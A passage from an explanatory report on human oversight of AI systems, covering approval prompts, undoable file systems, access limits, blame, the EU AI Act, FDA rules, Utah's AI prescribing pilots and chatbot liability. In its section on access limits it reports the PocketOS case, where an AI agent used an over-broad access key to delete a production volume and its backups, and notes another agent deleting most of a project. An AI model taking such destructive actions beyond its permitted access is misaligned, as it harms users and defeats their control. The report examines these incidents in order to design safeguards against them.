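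The fuller prompts also take longer and lead people to reject more safe requests. If ten of every 10,000 requests were unsafe and the results still held, replacing the short description with the consequence statement would stop about three more unsafe requests, but people would also reject about 580 more safe ones and take 47 more hours. Using the consequence statement for every command would therefore be unreasonable, but it would be sensible for the few that could expose patients' records or shut down equipment.

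The statement also has to be correct. The researchers' monitoring software, which tracks where each file's contents came from, detected 89.2% of 120 violations. A prompt that leaves out a violation the software missed could reassure the user about a harmful action.

A prompt can also show whether an action is reversible. Salerno and colleagues recommend this because practitioners already consider reversibility when judging requests, and 69.2% of their respondents were less willing to allow deletions. The warning "this also deletes the backups, and you cannot undo it" gives someone better grounds for stopping than the word "destroy" alone.

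### Undo

When mistakes can be reversed, less depends on the prompt. Of the harmful cases in Zhong and colleagues' collection where the outcome was known, 31% were easy to reverse, 29% took substantial work to reverse, and 40% involved at least some permanent loss.

Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that keeps an agent's changes separate from the user's real files until the user accepts them. Meanwhile, the agent sees its own changes and works normally. The system also records the state of the files after each command, so the agent can see what a command changed and return to an earlier state.

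The system was tested on 11 tasks in which a command had a hidden destructive side effect. The agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes appeared to fit the task but were still pending the user's decision. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with the system as without it, and users had fewer requests to answer.

In those three cases, the files were safe only if the user noticed the problem in the final review. The studies of programmers and agent logs suggest that many people would not notice it. Keeping a copy for some time after the user accepts the changes would help with mistakes found later.

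Some actions can't be undone. Whoever saw a leaked password still knows it, and setting a motor back to its old speed doesn't repair what it broke. The software has to prevent such actions or hold them until someone has checked them.

### Limits on what the agent can reach

The deletion of PocketOS's data in April 2026 shows how much an agent's access matters. According to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, the agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its login details. It found an access key that was meant for a limited purpose but allowed much more, and used it to delete a storage volume. The cloud provider's system did not require confirmation. The backups were on the same volume, and the most recent copy elsewhere was months old. Live Science reports that some of PocketOS's customers could not find the bookings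 of people who had arrived to collect rental cars.

A key that could not delete live data would have prevented this, whatever commands the model issued. Backups under a separate account would have made it much less serious. Neither measure depends on a person noticing a problem in time. Limits on access also reduce the harm if a web page, email or file that the agent reads contains hidden instructions. Willison similarly wants to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

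The limit has to apply to a command's effect rather than its wording. Some software blocks the usual command for deleting files, but an agent can still delete them with a line of Python. A rule in the file system or database stops both methods.

Limits that are too strict are also dangerous, because people remove them to get work done. Zhong and colleagues describe a user who turned off deletion protection so that an agent could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. YoloFS is meant to avoid this by prompting the user when an agent needs access that no rule covers, and by letting the user change the rules during the work. If it prompts too often, approval fatigue will return.

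For industrial machines, a separate controller can enforce a maximum speed or temperature regardless of what the chatbot sends. The controller would still allow a wrong value within those limits, for example if the model raised the speed by 10 instead of lowering it, so the operator would need to see the new value before the motor changed speed.

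## Who is responsible and what the law requires

If an operator approves a wrong motor setting suggested by a chatbot and the motor breaks, an investigator could blame the operator, the factory that bought the chatbot or the company that made it. The operator's mistake is the easiest to see because it came last.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argued that blame for an accident often falls on the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control over what the system did. Elish called such a person a *moral crumple zone* because they protect the technology by absorbing the blame, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

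One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. After a fault in the water supply, the reactor shut down automatically as designed, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. Backup pipes could not replace it because a worker had left their valves closed two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators had to infer the water level from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted.

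A *Los Angeles Times* headline read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". The presidential commission that investigated the Three Mile Island accident criticised the control room's design, but also wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures. Elish accepts that the operators made things worse, but she objects that this explanation leaves out the managers who had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe and the designers who gave the operators misleading instruments.

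Criminal liability can also fall on the person operating the system. After the Uber crash in Tempe, prosecutors charged the test car's operator but not the company. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

Elish's cases show how the pattern arises but not how common it is. The last person to act is sometimes the right one to blame. It helps to ask what that person could have known, how long they had to act and whether they had the power to stop the system. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to act, and their screen showed a false symbol. Grigorev had chosen his agent, given it access to his servers and read its plan to use the "destroy" command, so he is a much weaker example of a moral crumple zone.

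### Do oversight rules make bad systems acceptable?

Lawmakers often respond to the risks of automation by requiring human oversight. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 such policies. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials be free to override the software, and some require "meaningful" human involvement.

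Ben Green argues that nearly all the evidence suggests people can't reliably catch an algorithm's errors and biases, although policies that require human oversight assume they can. He says these policies also give agencies a false sense of security, so they adopt systems they should have rejected. When a system then causes harm, its vendor and the officials who chose it face less pressure, because someone was supposed to be checking it.

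Suppose an agency would reject software that wrongly stops 10% of the benefit payments it examines, but agrees to use it because a rule requires an official to confirm every decision. If the officials correct only a fifth of the errors, the agency still wrongly stops 8% of those payments. Without the rule, it would not have used the software.

Green would replace this with institutional oversight. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm, show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and submit the plan to democratic review. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this a promising alternative to relying on individual overseers.

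One reply to Green is that oversight can be tested. Poor results in some experiments don't show that every arrangement fails, and the radiologists in the MASAI trial used AI successfully while still making the final decision. Green's proposal also depends on testing, so the disagreement is mainly about the burden of proof. He wants evidence before an agency relies on human oversight, but many of the rules he criticises assume that it works.

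Another reply is that without human oversight, nobody may be able to change a wrong decision. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people the right to obtain human intervention in some fully automated decisions and to contest the result. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the researcher Cornelia Kutterer suggests that organisations planning human oversight look to that law for guidance.

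This is a good argument for giving someone the power to reverse decisions, but that person doesn't need to approve every case. Appeals also work only if people know something has gone wrong. A person who loses a benefit will notice, but a patient whose tumour the AI missed has no reason to appeal until symptoms appear. Medical systems therefore need checks that don't depend on complaints.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

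Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets the rule on human oversight for *high-risk* systems, which include AI for emergency patient triage and AI used as a safety component in water, gas or electricity supply. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as amended in July 2026.

Paragraph 1 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The aim of this oversight, under paragraph 2, is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee.

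Paragraph 3 requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. It divides the measures between the *provider*, which supplies the system, and the *deployer*, which uses it. The provider can build measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The example here is a radiologist who uses AI to read mammograms:

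| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | Example | What an "approve" button adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Knowing which tumours it tends to miss | Nothing |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Knowing that a low score may discourage a careful search | Nothing |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Knowing what a score of 8 out of 10 means | Nothing |
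| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Calling a woman back despite a low score | A chance to refuse the output beforehand, but perhaps no way to reverse it later |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system safely | Switching the AI off and returning to two human readers | No way to stop an action after approval |

Paragraph 5 adds a rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

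#### Awareness of automation bias

Clause (b) requires the provider to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, but doesn't require anyone to show that the overseers resist it. The trained doctors in the Pakistani trial still did worse when they were given flawed advice.

According to *EU AI Act human oversight*, Article 26(2) makes the deployer responsible for the overseers' competence, training, authority and support.

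This split of responsibility poorly matches the causes of automation bias. The provider designs the screen, but the hospital decides how many scans a radiologist must read in an hour. If the provider tests its system with two minutes per scan and the hospital allows ten seconds, the test provides little evidence about safety at the hospital. After an accident, each could reasonably say the other contributed. The provider could reduce this problem by stating in the instructions for use how much time and staffing its oversight measures require, since the Act obliges deployers to follow those instructions.

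#### Would an approval step be enough?

An ordinary approval step would probably not satisfy Article 14 by itself. It lets the overseer refuse an output, which covers only part of clause (d). If the approval prompt shows a command without its consequences, the overseer may also be unable to interpret what they are approving. Users approve coding agents' prompts at high rates, which shows how easily approval becomes routine.

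A provider could reply that Article 14 requires only what is appropriate and proportionate, and sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. For a simple system, an overseer's approval might be enough if they understand the system, have time to check and can stop it. But the word "effectively" in paragraph 1 is hard to reconcile with a reviewer who has no realistic chance of noticing a mistake. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published its *Human oversight guideline* to help companies apply the article, but courts will ultimately decide what the article means.

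The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the EU AI Act, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new date is December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as emergency triage, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already fall under other EU safety laws, such as many medical devices.

### When US law exempts decision software

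In the United States, a doctor's ability to check the AI can determine whether the software counts as a medical device at all. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but a 2016 law excludes software that meets all four of these conditions:

1. It does not process medical images, or signals from laboratory tests or sensors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
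3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or makes recommendations about them.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance from January 29, gives the agency's current interpretation. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces the text. The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by describing in plain language what the software is for, what data it needs, and how they developed and tested it. The output should also alert the doctor to missing or unexpected data for the particular patient.

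Software that lists treatments for kidney failure from published guidelines can be exempt from FDA oversight, but software that predicts a heart attack or similar event within the next 24 hours is not. According to the guidance, a professional making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation, and urgency increases automation bias. An AI that reads mammograms is a device because it processes images, even if it gives a clear basis for its results.

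#### What changed in 2026

The FDA published a first revision on January 6, 2026 and replaced it 23 days later. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* finds three main changes from the 2022 version.

The most important change is that the FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The revision also adds examples, some of which could affect the use of LLMs to summarise records.

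The other change concerns urgent decisions. According to an article in the National Law Review, the FDA removed most of the wording that made software for such decisions automatically fail the third condition. It now considers urgency, along with the level of automation, under the fourth condition. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental.

Under the rule on single recommendations, the doctor won't see the alternatives if the software wrongly concludes that only one treatment is suitable. But requiring a list would not necessarily be safer. The radiologists in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues followed a wrong diagnosis far more often when it came first in a list than when it was given as a short answer.

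A more general problem is that the fourth condition concerns what doctors are able to review, and a busy doctor may never open even a full explanation. The FDA notes that some developers may need to run usability tests. A test with deliberately wrong recommendations would show whether doctors use the explanation to find errors.

The exemption covers only software for health professionals. According to the guidance, software that supports patients or caregivers, or gives them recommendations, meets the definition of a device, though under other policies the FDA does not regulate some low-risk products.

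### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah is trying a different approach, in which human oversight decreases as the AI builds a record. In October, Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that the state had approved an AI from Nolla Health to write first-time acne prescriptions, with three stages of physician review.

Patients photograph their faces with Nolla's app and enter their medical history. The AI scores the acne and chooses one of eight medicines, all of which go on the skin. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* and HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describe the stages:

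| Patients | What the AI does | What physicians do |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Recommends a prescription | Two physicians must approve it before it goes to a pharmacy |
| Next 400 | Sends the prescription itself | Review every prescription afterwards, once a week |
| All later patients | Sends the prescription itself | Check a sample of at least 10% once a month |

On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the AI moves from level 5 (approval first) to about level 7 (correction afterwards).

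The AI advances only if its prescriptions match the physicians' decisions at least 95% of the time and it misses no "hard stops", which are conditions that rule out automatic treatment. These include pregnancy, severe acne and being under 18. After a severe adverse event, automatic prescriptions pause and physicians go back to reviewing every case.

These tests are useful but limited. If physicians see the AI's choice before forming their own opinion, automation bias could raise the agreement rate. For estimating how often the AI misses a hard stop, the number of patients who should trigger one matters more than the total number of patients. If only ten should have triggered one, catching all ten is still consistent with a true miss rate as high as about 26%. Nolla's medical adviser told KSL (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*) that the company had tested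 more than 10,000 cases beforehand, which could provide better evidence if enough of them involved hard stops.

#### What a sample can detect

Suppose the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions in a month and a physician checks 100 at random. This table shows how often the check would find no errors at all, either with a perfect reviewer or with one who recognises 40% of the errors they see:

| Wrong prescriptions among the 1,000 | Perfect reviewer finds none | Reviewer who recognises 40% finds none |
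|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 96% |
| 10 | 35% | 66% |
| 50 | Less than 1% | 13% |

A sample is therefore good at revealing common errors but can easily miss rare ones that affect only a small group, such as people with an unusual allergy. Checking more prescriptions from such groups would help, if the state can identify them in advance. Sampling also can't protect most individual patients, because 90% of the prescriptions get no routine review and a monthly check may come weeks after treatment starts.

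Utah made a related change to an earlier pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions. The AI originally became eligible for less supervision after 250 prescriptions in total. Now it needs 250 within each group of medicines, so a good record with common drugs no longer counts towards less common ones.

Patients can also report problems, either at Nolla's weekly check-ins or by contacting a clinician at any time. This should catch visible irritation, but not a skin condition that the AI mistook for acne and that causes no obvious trouble at first. The likely side effects of the permitted medicines are mild, which is a good reason to try this arrangement with acne before anything more dangerous.

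#### Whose name is on the prescription

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board wrote to the state to object to the renewal pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that the board feared inadequate clinical oversight and that regulators declined to suspend the pilot. Utah had waived its own restrictions on AI prescribing, and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). A physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews in the acne pilot.

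Every prescription in the pilots carries a licensed physician's name, but in the last stage of the acne pilot, that physician may never have seen the prescription. This could create a moral crumple zone, in which a doctor is held responsible for thousands of decisions that an AI made.

Utah has tried to keep the companies responsible. They must carry insurance for harm from the AI or set aside their own money to cover it, and they may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. Patients can still sue for malpractice, because the state waived only its own enforcement of certain professional rules.

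These conditions make it more likely that an injured patient can get compensation, but they don't settle who pays. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Stanford health law professor Michelle Mello says it is unclear whether the company behind a prescribing AI has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription. She said in June 2026 that courts had not worked this out, mostly because nobody had asked them to.

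### When a chatbot gives false information

The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. But Air Canada did not give the reduction after travel, as another page on its website explained, and it refused to pay.

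Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. He did not have to check one part of the website against another. It ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

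The Moffatt decision does not bind other courts, and a claim over medical advice would be harder to prove. Moffatt could show exactly how much money the false statement had cost him, but a patient who stayed home with a headache would have to show that earlier treatment would have changed the outcome. The company might also reply that the patient had not mentioned the decisive symptom.

American courts have begun to hear cases about physical harm linked to chatbots. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a companion chatbot after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the claims to proceed and treated the app as a product for the claims about its design. The judge declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the US Constitution. The ruling did not decide whether the app had caused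 the death, and the parties later agreed to settle.

#### Actions by agents

Responsibility for an agent's actions partly depends on older rules about automated transactions. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), under which software can form a contract even if no person reviewed what it did. If a hospital's agent orders 1,000 infusion pumps instead of 100, the hospital can't cancel the order merely because no employee saw it.

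Under the same act, individuals who make a mistake while dealing with someone else's software may be able to undo the transaction if the software gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error and they act promptly. A confirmation screen can therefore have legal consequences for the company that provides it, even if most people click through it without reading.

California has also limited the defence that Air Canada tried. Since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI can't avoid liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute that the AI caused the harm, or argue that someone else was partly at fault. In a case like Grigorev's, a court could have to divide responsibility between the agent's maker and the user who let the command run.

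### What disclaimers achieve

A warning that a chatbot can make mistakes may help its maker in court. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a radio host sued because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the host had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT had given the journalist warnings and he had not believed the claim. The court also found that the host had not proved negligence or damage. The decision concerned defamation, so it doesn't show that a warning would defeat a lawsuit from someone who followed a chatbot's dangerous medical advice.

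A disclaimer can't remove every kind of liability. In the UK, a business can't use its terms to exclude liability to consumers for death or injury caused by its negligence. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and prevents manufacturers from using contracts to exclude liability to injured people. Member states must put it into national law by December 9, 2026. Someone who never agreed to the terms, such as a pedestrian or a patient whose doctor used the chatbot, has a stronger argument that the terms don't apply to them.

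Disclaimers can affect regulation too, because whether software is a medical device depends on its intended use. OpenAI describes ChatGPT Health as not intended for diagnosis or treatment. That statement is evidence of the intended use, but US regulators can also consider how a company designs and promotes its product.

A general disclaimer does little for safety. It appears under right and wrong answers alike, so it does not help users tell them apart. A specific warning, such as a chatbot telling a vomiting patient "this advice may be unsafe if you have diabetes," is more useful because it names a fact that could change the patient's decision.
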